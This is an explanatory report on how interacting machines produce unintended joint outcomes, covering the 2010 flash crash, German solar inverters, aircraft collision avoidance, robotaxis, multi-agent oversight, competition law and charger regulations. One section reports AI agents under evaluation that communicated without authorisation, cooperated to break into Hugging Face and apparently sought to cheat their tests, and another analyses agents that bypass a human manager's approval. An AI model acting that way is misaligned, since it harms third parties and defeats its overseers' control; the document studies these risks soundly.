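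Staff of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, completed the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. At 2:32 p.m. on May 6, a fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

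A rule like this is normally cautious, because a busy market can absorb more sales than a quiet one. But trading volume can also rise because the same contracts keep changing hands. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Once these programs held as many contracts as their limits allowed, they began selling them to one another, which is known as "hot potato" trading. According to the staff report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in one 14-second stretch and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

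This activity raised the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) reports that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. If a market trades 10,000 contracts a minute, a program that follows the 9% rule sells 900 a minute. If the volume rises to 80,000, it sells 7,200, even if the number of buyers who want to keep the contracts hasn't changed. According to the staff report, the fund company had made a sale of this size before, but that one took more than five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

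On 6 May its program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate in the journal version of their paper that all the firms acting as go-betweens, fast and slow, together never held more than 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1% since 2:32.

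Other traders spread the fall to ordinary shares by buying the cheap E-minis and selling the shares in the index they track. Accenture, a consulting firm whose shares had been worth about $40, briefly traded at one cent, and a share of Apple sold for almost $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

The fall in the E-mini stopped when the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, but Aldrich and colleagues are not certain that the pause ended it. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been reaching the market later and later, and when the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late. Prices started to recover just after this labeling began, as well as just after the pause. Traders may have returned because they could again tell old prices from new ones, though Aldrich and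 colleagues call this idea preliminary.

### The dispute over what caused it

In 2015 American authorities brought charges against Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, and said he had helped cause the crash. Sarao used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, an illegal practice known as spoofing. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the program ran for more than four hours on the day of the crash, changed its orders over 81,000 times, and at times accounted for 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the order book. Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. The court order relies on the regulators' earlier findings to link that imbalance to the crash.

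Aldrich and colleagues tested that step and found little support for it. Sarao's program kept its orders at least three or four price points away from the best offer, where they were unlikely to result in a sale. On the days they examined, imbalances that deep in the order book had almost no effect on the prices that followed. The timing also counts against the charge, because the program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., about two minutes before the steepest part of the fall began. Aldrich and colleagues conclude that the big sale and an already unsettled market are enough to explain the crash. They can't rule out that another firm's program reacted to the deep orders, because firms keep their programs secret.

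The role of high-frequency traders in the crash is also disputed. In a 2014 revision of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues say that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The traders' programs often buy or sell the last few contracts available at a given price just before the price moves, which leaves slower traders with a worse price. This speeds up price movements, whether small ones on a calm day or a fall that is already under way. The journal version is more cautious, and its main finding is that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change when prices collapsed.

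Similarity between the programs may have contributed to the crash, in addition to their reactions to one another. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the firms that bought from the fund company generally used similar algorithms, so they pushed the price in the same direction at the same time.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry rejected the official account altogether. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never placed orders that would execute immediately and so could not have driven the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen later studied the fund company's own records and found that about half of its orders were of that kind.

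Of the five cases, this one comes closest to the definition of uncontrolled cooperation. The programs belonged to different operators and adjusted to one another through the order book, and none of the operators had set out to cause the crash. Even Sarao was trying to profit from small price movements, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen a crash. The fund company's sale was probably necessary for the crash, but its earlier sale suggests that size alone was not enough.

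### Germany's 50.2 hertz rule

The European electricity grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz. The frequency rises when power stations feed in more power than people are using, and falls when they feed in too little. Every device connected to the grid can measure the frequency, so it works as a signal they all receive at once.

In 2005 and 2006 Germany began requiring small generators on local networks, including solar panels, to switch off immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Döring, of the consulting firm Ecofys, notes that solar power played a negligible part at the time. A few panels switching off during a surplus of power do no harm and help a little.

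After the number of solar panels had grown, a study by Ecofys found that solar plants with a capacity of about 9 gigawatts would shut down abruptly if the frequency reached 50.2 hertz on a sunny day, according to the economics ministry (BMWi) page *Grid-related ancillary services*. If a surplus of 3 gigawatts had pushed the frequency to that limit, losing 9 gigawatts of solar power would turn the surplus into a shortage of 6 gigawatts. The continental European grid keeps about 3 gigawatts ready for sudden losses, so the frequency would keep falling, and grid operators might have to cut off customers to save the rest of the system.

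Such a high frequency is rare, but it occurred in November 2006, when a fault split the European grid into three parts and the frequency in the north-eastern part briefly rose above 51 hertz. Far fewer solar panels were in use then.

The machines were inverters, which convert a solar panel's output into the kind of current the grid uses. Their owners wanted to sell solar power, and their makers wanted to comply with the connection rules. The inverters exchanged no messages, but every make would have switched off at the same frequency because the rules required it.

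FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) shows that engineers considered two main ways of changing this. An inverter can reduce its output gradually as the frequency rises, or different types can switch off at different frequencies. In the example with a 3-gigawatt surplus, if the 9 gigawatts were split into ten equal groups that switched off at different frequencies, the first four groups would remove 3.6 gigawatts. The frequency would then stop rising, and the other six groups would stay on. Under the old rule, no inverter could stay on because others had already switched off.

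A German ordinance that came into force on 26 July 2012 ordered the retrofit. By FNN's count, it would affect about 315,000 installations with capacities above 10 kilowatts. Local network operators had to send technicians to change the settings within three years, and owners had to let them, according to *technische Vorgaben für die SystemStabilitätsVerordnung (SysStabV)* (2012), a notice from the network operator Stadtwerke Flensburg. Smaller systems on family homes were exempt.

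pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reports that about 200,000 installations had new settings by August 2014. One group of 90,000 was due to be finished that May, but the work ran late because it involved network operators, owners, installers and inverter makers. The original mistake was a single number in a technical rule, but correcting it required visits to several hundred thousand buildings. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that inverters across Europe have had to respond in stages since 2018, and that this has already helped to steady the grid on some occasions.

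This was correlated behaviour, like that of the chargers on the night tariff, not cooperation. Engineers found the danger by calculation before it did any damage, so nobody knows how bad the blackout would have been. No owner or maker chose the risk. The people who wrote the rule chose the simultaneous switch-off, but for a grid with hardly any solar power.

### How two aircraft agree to avoid each other

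Airliners carry a collision-avoidance unit called TCAS. It is one of the few systems in which machines with different owners routinely reach agreement within seconds. They do this by following a fixed procedure.

About once a second, the unit sends a radio query to nearby aircraft. Their replies contain their altitude, and the time each reply takes to arrive gives the distance. The unit then estimates how long it will be until the two aircraft are closest:

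time left ≈ distance / closing speed

Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots would meet in 36 seconds. At cruising altitude, the collision-avoidance unit alerts the pilots to the other aircraft when about 48 seconds remain, and issues an avoidance instruction at about 35 seconds.

The unit calculates how much vertical distance there would be between the aircraft if its own pilots climbed or descended, and normally picks the direction that gives more. It then sends the other unit a message that rules out the same direction. If the first unit has chosen a climb, for example, the message bars the second aircraft from passing above the first, so the second unit has to instruct its pilots to descend.

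If both units choose the same direction at the same moment, each receives a message that conflicts with its own choice. Every aircraft's radio equipment has a unique identification number, and the procedure requires the unit with the higher number to reverse its choice. This prevents the units from repeatedly switching together, as two internet routers can when each is set to prefer routes through the other.

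### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen, a town on Lake Constance in southern Germany. A Swiss air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report:

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
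| --- | --- |
| 50 | Both TCAS units alerted their pilots to the other aircraft |
| 43 | The controller told the passenger jet to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the passenger jet to climb and the cargo plane to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated the instruction to descend |
| 0 | The aircraft collided |

The cargo pilots followed TCAS and the passenger jet's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died.

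The two units had correctly coordinated opposite manoeuvres, and the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed them. The controller, who was also trying to separate the aircraft, instructed the other plane to descend, which would have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level. But the units had no link to his screen, so he didn't know that they had just assigned the descent to the cargo plane and the climb to the other. He was working alone at two workstations, and maintenance that night had disabled his telephone lines and part of his own collision warning system.

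The investigators also blamed the international guidance on what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed, which was incomplete and partly contradictory, and the passenger jet's manual, which gave priority to the controller's instructions. Aviation authorities later clarified that pilots must follow TCAS. A later version of the TCAS software is also better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite of what it was told.

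Überlingen does not meet the definition, although it is often cited as an example of machines failing to work together. The machines correctly followed a protocol written to make them cooperate, and TCAS is not strictly an autonomous machine because it only advises pilots. Coordination failed between two separate systems for keeping aircraft apart, one automatic and one human, which shared the same goal. Hammond and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination.

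### Driverless taxis in San Francisco

In the summer of 2024, people who lived beside a parking lot in San Francisco complained that driverless taxis were honking at one another at four in the morning. The lot belonged to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and its cars waited there between rides. Waymo said it had recently added a feature that made its cars honk when another vehicle reversed too close to them. The feature worked well in traffic, but in a crowded lot that vehicle was usually another Waymo, so the cars set off one another's horns as they moved in and out of their spaces.

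Waymo's cars honked when their sensors detected one another in the lot. The honking was meant to reduce low-speed collisions, and Waymo addressed the resulting noise with a software update. The noise was a joint outcome, since a single car in an empty lot would have stayed silent. But all the cars belonged to one operator, which could change them all at once, so the incident fits only part of the definition of uncontrolled cooperation.

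On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped at or in junctions, holding up other traffic and one another. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. So many sent requests at about the same time that the answers came late, and the company suspended its service that evening.

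A queue like this grows quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute but receive 60 a minute for ten minutes. By then 400 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 20 minutes. Requesting help is a sensible rule for a single car, and it had presumably worked on ordinary days, when few cars needed help at once.

The requests were correlated because the cars ran the same software and were responding to the same power cut. They also interacted, because each request delayed the others, much as Anthropic's agents crowded one another out of a shared job system. The evidence for both Waymo episodes is mainly residents' videos and the company's own explanations, which don't include a count of how often its cars obstruct one another on a normal day.

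### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they communicated without authorisation and carried out the attack together. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no human directed the attack, which subsided as the agents' test runs ended. OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests after a security alert on 19 July.

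The agents' aim is in dispute. OpenAI stresses that they were looking for answers to their test questions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. It is also unclear how far the agents led one another astray. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) notes that the agents that joined in were probably already looking for a way to cheat. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), written the day OpenAI published its report, said that some matters remained undisclosed.

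This is the only one of the five cases in which machines worked out for themselves how to cooperate. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. The case meets every part of the definition except the one about different operators, because all the agents belonged to OpenAI and Hugging Face was the victim.

Anderson also discusses a 2025 spying campaign in which hackers divided the work among several Claude agents. People planned that campaign and chose its goal, so it was not uncontrolled cooperation.

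### The Facebook bots

A much older and better-known story dates from the summer of 2017, when news sites reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots in alarm after they invented a secret language.

In a negotiation experiment, Facebook's researchers gave the two bots a set of books, hats and balls to divide, and assigned each bot different values for the items. The bots first learned from negotiations between people, then practised against each other. During practice they earned points for a good deal but none for writing proper English, so their sentences turned into repetitive strings of ordinary English words. The researchers wanted bots that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable. One of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, said publicly that changing the settings of an experiment is not the same as shutting down an AI.

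Both programs belonged to one laboratory, they were negotiating as instructed, and nothing outside the experiment changed as a result, so this was not an uncontrolled incident. The odd language was a real side effect, and it shows that programs rewarded only for results may stop writing in a way that people can follow.

### Shared rules and fast reactions

The cases differ in how the machines affected one another and in how many operators were involved:

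| Case | How the machines affected one another | Different operators? | What it was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash of 2010 | orders and prices in a public market | yes | mutual reaction, partly correlated |
| 50.2 hertz rule | one signal, the grid frequency | yes | correlated behaviour |
| Überlingen | radio messages under a protocol | yes | designed cooperation that people overrode |
| Waymo honking | sensors | no | mutual reaction |
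| Waymo and the power cut | a shared queue for human help | no | correlated requests that caused congestion |
| Hugging Face | unauthorised messages | no | cooperation that the agents worked out themselves |

Only the agents in the last case offered one another help, asked for favours and divided up work. The TCAS units exchange proposals of a sort, but they cannot bargain because a fixed rule settles every disagreement. In the remaining cases, the trouble came from many machines sharing a rule or from machines reacting to one another faster than people could follow.

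The rules were mostly reasonable when written. Selling in proportion to volume is prudent in a normal market, switching off solar panels during a power surplus helps when there are few of them, and asking for help at a dead traffic light is careful driving. Each rule stopped working when many machines applied it at once, or when other machines changed the quantity it relied on.

The Hugging Face case may be a sign that this pattern is changing. Anderson mentions a similar finding from Britain's AI Security Institute, which reported in August 2026 that agents running on an Anthropic model had coordinated across separate tests. Agents that can write messages and plan for days have more ways to cooperate than an inverter does. But both cases come from cybersecurity tests, and OpenAI had reduced its agents' usual safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often agents in everyday use would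 coordinate.

### Why the reports are a biased sample

A handful of cases can't show which kind of problem is most common, because an event has to pass several filters before anyone reports it.

People readily notice machines acting together when the result is a crash that wipes out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes, or honking that wakes the neighbours at four in the morning. They may miss it when petrol costs three cents a litre more than it should or a transformer wears out a few years early. Even specialists can overlook the signs. One team at OpenAI saw some of the agents' unauthorised communication in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise what it meant.

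For an incident to be investigated properly, an organisation needs both the duty to investigate and the necessary records. Aviation has accident bureaus and flight recorders, and financial exchanges time-stamp every order. A household has no investigator and no such records, so if a heater causes a window to open, probably no one will record it.

The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose there are 10 sudden crashes and 100 slow price rises, and investigators write reports on nine of the crashes but only one of the price rises. Readers will conclude that crashes are the main problem, even though price rises are ten times as common.

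Investigators also depend on what the organisations involved let them see. Kirilenko and colleagues write that the CFTC closed academic access to the trading data after they had published their first results, so they could not estimate one of the costs they wanted to measure. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which shared over a thousand full transcripts but could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in the report.

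Records rarely include successes either, and few people outside aviation have heard of the many encounters that TCAS units have resolved safely. The 50.2 hertz problem is unusual because it was documented at length without an accident, and only because engineers calculated the combined effect that all the inverters would have.

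## Why no single operator can oversee the whole

Waymo could stop its cars from honking at one another because it operated all of them. No trading firm could have stopped the 2010 flash crash this way, because each firm controlled only its own programs. How much anyone can see, stop or correct what machines do together depends largely on who has authority over them.

### Three levels of shared governance

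The Gradient Institute's report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three levels of authority. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share agreed rules, or there may be no common authority. The pair of interacting agents with the least governance in common determines a system's level. Reid and colleagues designed the scheme for language-model agents and don't claim that it fits other machines, but the same question of authority arises with chargers and routers.

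The AI Village, a public experiment, has one operator, the non-profit Sage. Its agents come from several AI developers and share a group chat and files. In mid-2025 one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. A Claude agent looking for the list created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Sage could see the chat and the files, end the search and eventually ban o3. Even so, four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

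An online marketplace is a typical example of a system governed by agreed rules. Suppose its terms forbid collusion, but the sellers' pricing agents learn to match one another's price increases. Each seller can see what its own agent did. The marketplace can see everyone's prices and suspend the agents, but it can't rewrite a seller's program. A lasting correction therefore needs the help of the sellers, who are profiting from the high prices.

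Even stopping the machines is difficult when no one has authority over all of them. Suppose agents at dozens of organisations use the same free online tool, and an attacker alters it so that its answers contain hidden instructions. Some agents obey the instructions, and others pass them on in summaries. Each organisation sees only an odd request or two. Whoever runs the tool can withdraw it, but can't recall instructions that are already circulating.

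A company can also move to a different level without changing anything itself. For example, it may completely govern a customer-service agent that it built to talk to people. Once customers start sending their own agents, the system includes machines the company has no authority over.

### Each operator sees only its own records

When two companies' agents make a deal, each company normally logs only its own agent's actions. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs both logs and a reliable way to match the agents in one to those in the other. Even then, the records may be misleading if the agents use the same term differently. If "deadline" means the dispatch date to the supplier's agent and the delivery date to the buyer's, the supplier's log will show a deadline met and the buyer's will show one missed.

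A complete log may also contain nothing suspicious. In the marketplace example, each seller's records show an agent responding sensibly to the prices it sees, and the problem appears only when someone compares all the sellers' records. Internet operators have the same difficulty with stuck backup routes, because part of the cause is in another network's settings.

Sharing the records more widely also has risks, because they may contain customers' data and rival shops could use one another's pricing logs to collude.

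### Switching off one machine may not end the outcome

Some agents can start other agents and give them work. Reid and colleagues warn that if an operator shuts down only the supervising agent, the ones it started may keep running with nobody in charge of them.

A commitment can also stand after the operator corrects the mistake behind it. In one of the report's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000. It lowers the limit, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes the deal above the new limit. The company can't cancel the order alone, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

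Removing a machine can make matters worse. By the formula for repeated price competition, three equal sellers of an identical product need a discount factor of about 0.67 to sustain a monopoly price, but two need only 0.5. If the sellers' discount factor is 0.6 and the marketplace suspends one of the three for suspicious pricing, the remaining two can sustain a price that the three could not. Germany's 50.2 hertz rule carried a similar danger because it made solar panels switch off all at once.

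A failure that spreads across several platforms may require all of them to stop at once. Reid and colleagues point out that no single operator can order this, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it caused such an interruption.

### Machines act faster than people can review

Suppose ten agents each make 20 decisions an hour, day and night, for a total of 4,800 a day. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can check 240 in an eight-hour shift, or 5% of them. Checking them all would take 20 reviewers, and doubling the number of agents would raise that to 40.

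Reviewers are likely to speed up instead. Reid and colleagues describe how people come to trust automated output too readily, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skill to judge them. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through. A deal between companies may also go ahead before either side has reviewed it, and the supplier may have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors by the time someone does.

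Slowing the machines down would not solve the whole problem. Margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software. A manager with time to approve every price change might have found nothing wrong with any of them, because the harm came from the changes in combination.

### Blame when every part worked as specified

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may fail to find the cause of a joint outcome. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but too complicated to show which step was decisive. There may also be no decisive step, because the harm came from many reasonable actions together. Better records help with the first two problems, but in the third case only the whole set of agents can count as the cause. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists how to divide responsibility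 among interacting agents as an open research problem.

Dividing up a job can create such a gap even within one organisation. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compares news recommendation systems built by a single agent with those built by a manager agent and several sub-agents. The single agent combined a language model with fixed safeguards in 30 of 50 runs, while the group relied on a language model in 37 of 50, almost always without explicit safeguards. The paper concludes that a group of well-behaved agents won't necessarily behave well unless the division of work preserves the limits that apply to the whole job.

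An investigator who identifies the agent responsible may still not find its owner. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents per person. A large group of seemingly independent agents may therefore belong to only a few people.

### Agents that accept correction in a group that does not

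As Anderson notes, a group may lack safety properties that its members have, so watching agents individually can miss what the group does. One such property is corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people intervene or switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigible agents can form a group that is not corrigible.

In one model, each agent controls one action. It can act without asking, wait for a human to decide, or switch itself off. The agent is unsure how much good the action would do. The human knows, but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Waiting therefore lets the human stop a harmful action, but the human might stop a useful one by mistake.

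Suppose that the agent's estimate of the benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that β measures how error-prone the human is. An agent on its own is willing to wait when:

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent defers to the human if it is unsure enough about the action. It counts as individually corrigible if it would wait when every other agent is off.

The paper's example is a firm with two advertising campaigns, each controlled by an agent, and one marketing manager. Both σ² and β are 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 if it runs alone, and the other campaign to lose 0.48 if that one runs alone. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait if the other were off. If both campaigns run, they share a budget:

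joint profit = 0.4 × profit of campaign A + 0.6 × profit of campaign B

The table gives the profit that each agent expects, with agent A's figure first:

| | B acts | B waits | B is off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B waits, A expects 0.41 from acting and 0.39 from waiting, so it acts. B would wait if A did, but when A acts, B expects 0.10 from acting and 0.03 from waiting. Both therefore launch their campaigns without asking the manager. This is the only equilibrium in which each agent makes a definite choice, and both expect less from it than they would if both waited.

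Each agent acts because it expects the other campaign to lose money, and waiting would let the manager run only that one. The formula gives the same result. When campaign B is already running, adding campaign A changes the profit by 0.4 × (profit of A − profit of B). Agent A expects this change to be about 0.38, with a variance of 0.32. The limit is now only 0.16, so A no longer waits.

Corrigibility carries over to the group if the joint profit is the sum of the separate profits. Launching campaign A then adds the same amount whatever B does, so A's reasons for waiting don't change. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for two agents, and the argument extends to any number. But a small departure from this sum can break the result. If an agent expects its action to earn 0.40 alone, and running both actions adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, its expected contribution rises to 0.55, above the limit of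 0.5.

The proof rests on restrictive assumptions. The two agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs. They answer to one human manager, everyone shares the same actual profit, and the joint profit depends only on what each action would earn alone. The manager must also sometimes make mistakes, because waiting would never be worse than acting if the manager always chose correctly. The example is fragile too, since A prefers acting to waiting by only 0.02 when B waits. Agents that could talk might agree to wait. The theorem shows that checking each agent alone does not guarantee a corrigible group, but it does not show how often real groups would resist correction.

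Agents with different owners could be harder to correct. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with invented payoffs for two countries' cyber-defence systems. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Each system does best by doing what the other does. Both waiting and both acting are therefore equilibria, and the systems can end up in the worse one just because each expects the other to act.

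### Why competition law requires an agreement

Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* explains that the federal Sherman Act and California's Cartwright Act both prohibit agreements that restrain trade, such as price fixing. Without an agreement, charging the same high price as a rival is usually legal. A shop may have its own good reasons for matching a public price, and a court would struggle to tell it what to charge instead. When there is an agreement, the court has a specific act to forbid, but it may find no such act when two programs separately learn to keep prices high.

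California amended its law, effective 1 January 2026, to cover the "common pricing algorithm", which Cleary Gottlieb describes as one that has at least two users and draws on competitors' data. According to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 16729* (2026), it is illegal to use or distribute such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends.

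Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* argues that the law may ban little that was previously legal, because it still requires a conspiracy or coercion. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) treats coercion as a new basis for liability and warns that its scope is uncertain.

The larger change may be in what a complaint must contain. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint under the Cartwright Act now has to make an agreement plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Morgan Lewis describes this as more permissive than the federal standard. Plaintiffs whose complaint survives this early stage usually get access to the defendants' internal records, which are often the only way to learn how a pricing program works.

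New York went further, but only for housing. Since 15 December 2025, a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the recommendation of software with a "coordinating function" is treated as having made an unlawful agreement, as Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) explains. So tenants don't have to show that the landlords promised one another anything. The ban also applies to companies that operate or license such software, according to Wilson Sonsini's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting* (2025). RealPage, which makes property management software, challenged the law in court before it took effect, as Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025) reported.

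Both laws mainly target software that connects competitors. If two petrol stations in California each built their own pricing program and the programs learned to match each other's prices, neither program would count as "common".

### Harm from several makers' products

Suppose a smart heater warms a room until another company's device opens the window, and rain ruins the carpet. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they were not negligent. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with it. The heater's maker therefore can't rely only on how the heater behaves on its own.

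If both products are defective and caused the damage, the owner can claim the full amount from either maker. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the owner has shown to be likely. But if neither product is defective, the directive gives the owner no claim, even if the two work badly together.

The directive also leaves out some of the main harms from joint outcomes. People can claim compensation for injury and for damage to private property or data, but not for overpaying or for damage to property used only for business, such as a network company's transformer. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and older products remain under the 1985 rules.

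The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly assigns duties for each AI system separately, to the company that provides it and the organisation that uses it. Providers of high-risk systems must also analyse interactions with other AI systems, where relevant, as part of their monitoring after sale. But the Act puts nobody in charge of the combined behaviour of several providers' systems.

### The case that existing rules are enough

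Many shared systems work well without a single overseer. Reid and colleagues give the example of a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries follow common international rules. Internet routing is usually stable without a central controller. In January 2026, Mastercard introduced a service in Australia that lets the shop and the banks recognise when an AI agent, rather than the cardholder, has made a purchase.

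Companies also have long experience of managing people who make mistakes or have conflicting interests. They limit what each employee may do, require a second person to approve large payments, keep records and check their suppliers. Reid and colleagues think that much of this can extend to AI agents. They see less precedent for failures at machine speed, for thousands of copies with the same flaw, or for agents that dismissal and lawsuits don't deter. Lawsuits can still deter an agent's owner, though, if someone can identify the owner and prove the case.

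There is little evidence of new harm. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to work together. Agents that dealt with customers mostly had narrow tasks, and often only one was active at a time. Darius and colleagues say that research on the large-scale risks of interacting AI is only beginning.

That is a good reason not to assume that every shared system needs a new regulator. But the lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety, because Reid and colleagues found no shared collection of the subtler failures that companies discover internally.

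## Measures against unwanted joint behaviour and how well they work

A government can prevent some joint outcomes by requiring the same small change in every machine, as Britain did with home electric-car chargers in 2021. Nobody has to be in charge of the whole group for this to work. Other measures need someone who can halt a market, fine a seller or compare several companies' records.

### Random delay

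Regulation 11 of *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* requires chargers to wait a random time before they start charging or change the charging rate. By default the delay is up to 600 seconds, and the charger picks a new one each time, to the nearest second. Because the rule covers decreases as well as increases, it also spreads out a mass switch-off. Chargers must be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum delay must be remotely adjustable. The owner can cancel the delay, and it doesn't apply if the charger has already waited a similar random time or is providing a "response" service to the electricity system.

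If 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each start at ten in the evening, demand jumps by 700 megawatts at once. Random delays make the rise gradual, which power stations can follow much more easily. With delays of up to 600 seconds, about 167 chargers start each second and demand climbs by about 1.2 megawatts per second. With delays of up to 1,800 seconds, it climbs by about 0.4 megawatts per second.

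The peak is still 700 megawatts, because the first cars are still charging when the last ones start. If each car charges for a time D and the starts are spread evenly over a window W, then:

peak = number of chargers × power of each × D/W (or × 1 if D is longer than W)

If cars need three hours to charge, a random delay of up to ten minutes does not lower peak demand. Halving the peak would require spreading the starts over six hours. But if electricity is cheap for only six hours, every car has to start in the first three to finish in time, so all 100,000 are briefly charging at once. A scheduler could keep demand at 350 megawatts throughout by charging half the cars in the first three hours and half in the next three. If ten cars overload a transformer, the random delay relieves it for at most ten minutes.

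The British government's impact assessment, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (BEIS, 2021), justified the rule with a British charging trial called Electric Nation. Drivers in the trial who had chosen to delay their charging caused a surge at 22:00 that was larger than the normal early-evening peak. The surge stayed within the substation's limits, probably because other demand was low at that hour. The government chose ten minutes because people worried that a longer wait would annoy drivers.

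The delay is cheap to add. Manufacturers told BEIS that it was a fairly simple software feature, and the assessment estimates a one-off cost of £20,000 per manufacturer, or about £2 million for the 90 to 100 manufacturers then in the market. The benefit is unknown because the assessment puts no monetary value on a more stable grid. Its estimated net benefit of £500 million for the regulations as a whole comes from moving charging to cheaper hours.

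The rule has applied to new private chargers since 30 June 2022, according to the UK government's *Regulations*, a guide for sellers. It doesn't cover chargers sold before then, or public ones.

The delay rule also had a loophole. The government meant to let owners cancel the delay for a single charge, for instance when they needed the car soon. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) reports that some companies read the rule as allowing a permanent off switch. If the owners of 30% of the chargers in the example had used such a switch, 210 megawatts of demand would still come on at once.

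The UK government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026* closes the loophole by restoring the delay the next time the owner uses the charger. It also extends the delay to heat pumps, storage heaters and home batteries from the end of 2027. The government also proposed that appliances restart at random times after a power cut, at first as voluntary good practice and from 2029 as a legal requirement. BEAMA (2026), a manufacturers' trade body, replied that the regulations could not work as drafted and asked for changes to keep costs down.

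The draft keeps an exception for appliances directly controlled by a company that manages many of them. Such a company could still start charging thousands of cars at once, as the scheduling software in the trial of 96 homes did on a small scale. The UK government has therefore also consulted on licence conditions for these companies.

### Limits and trading halts

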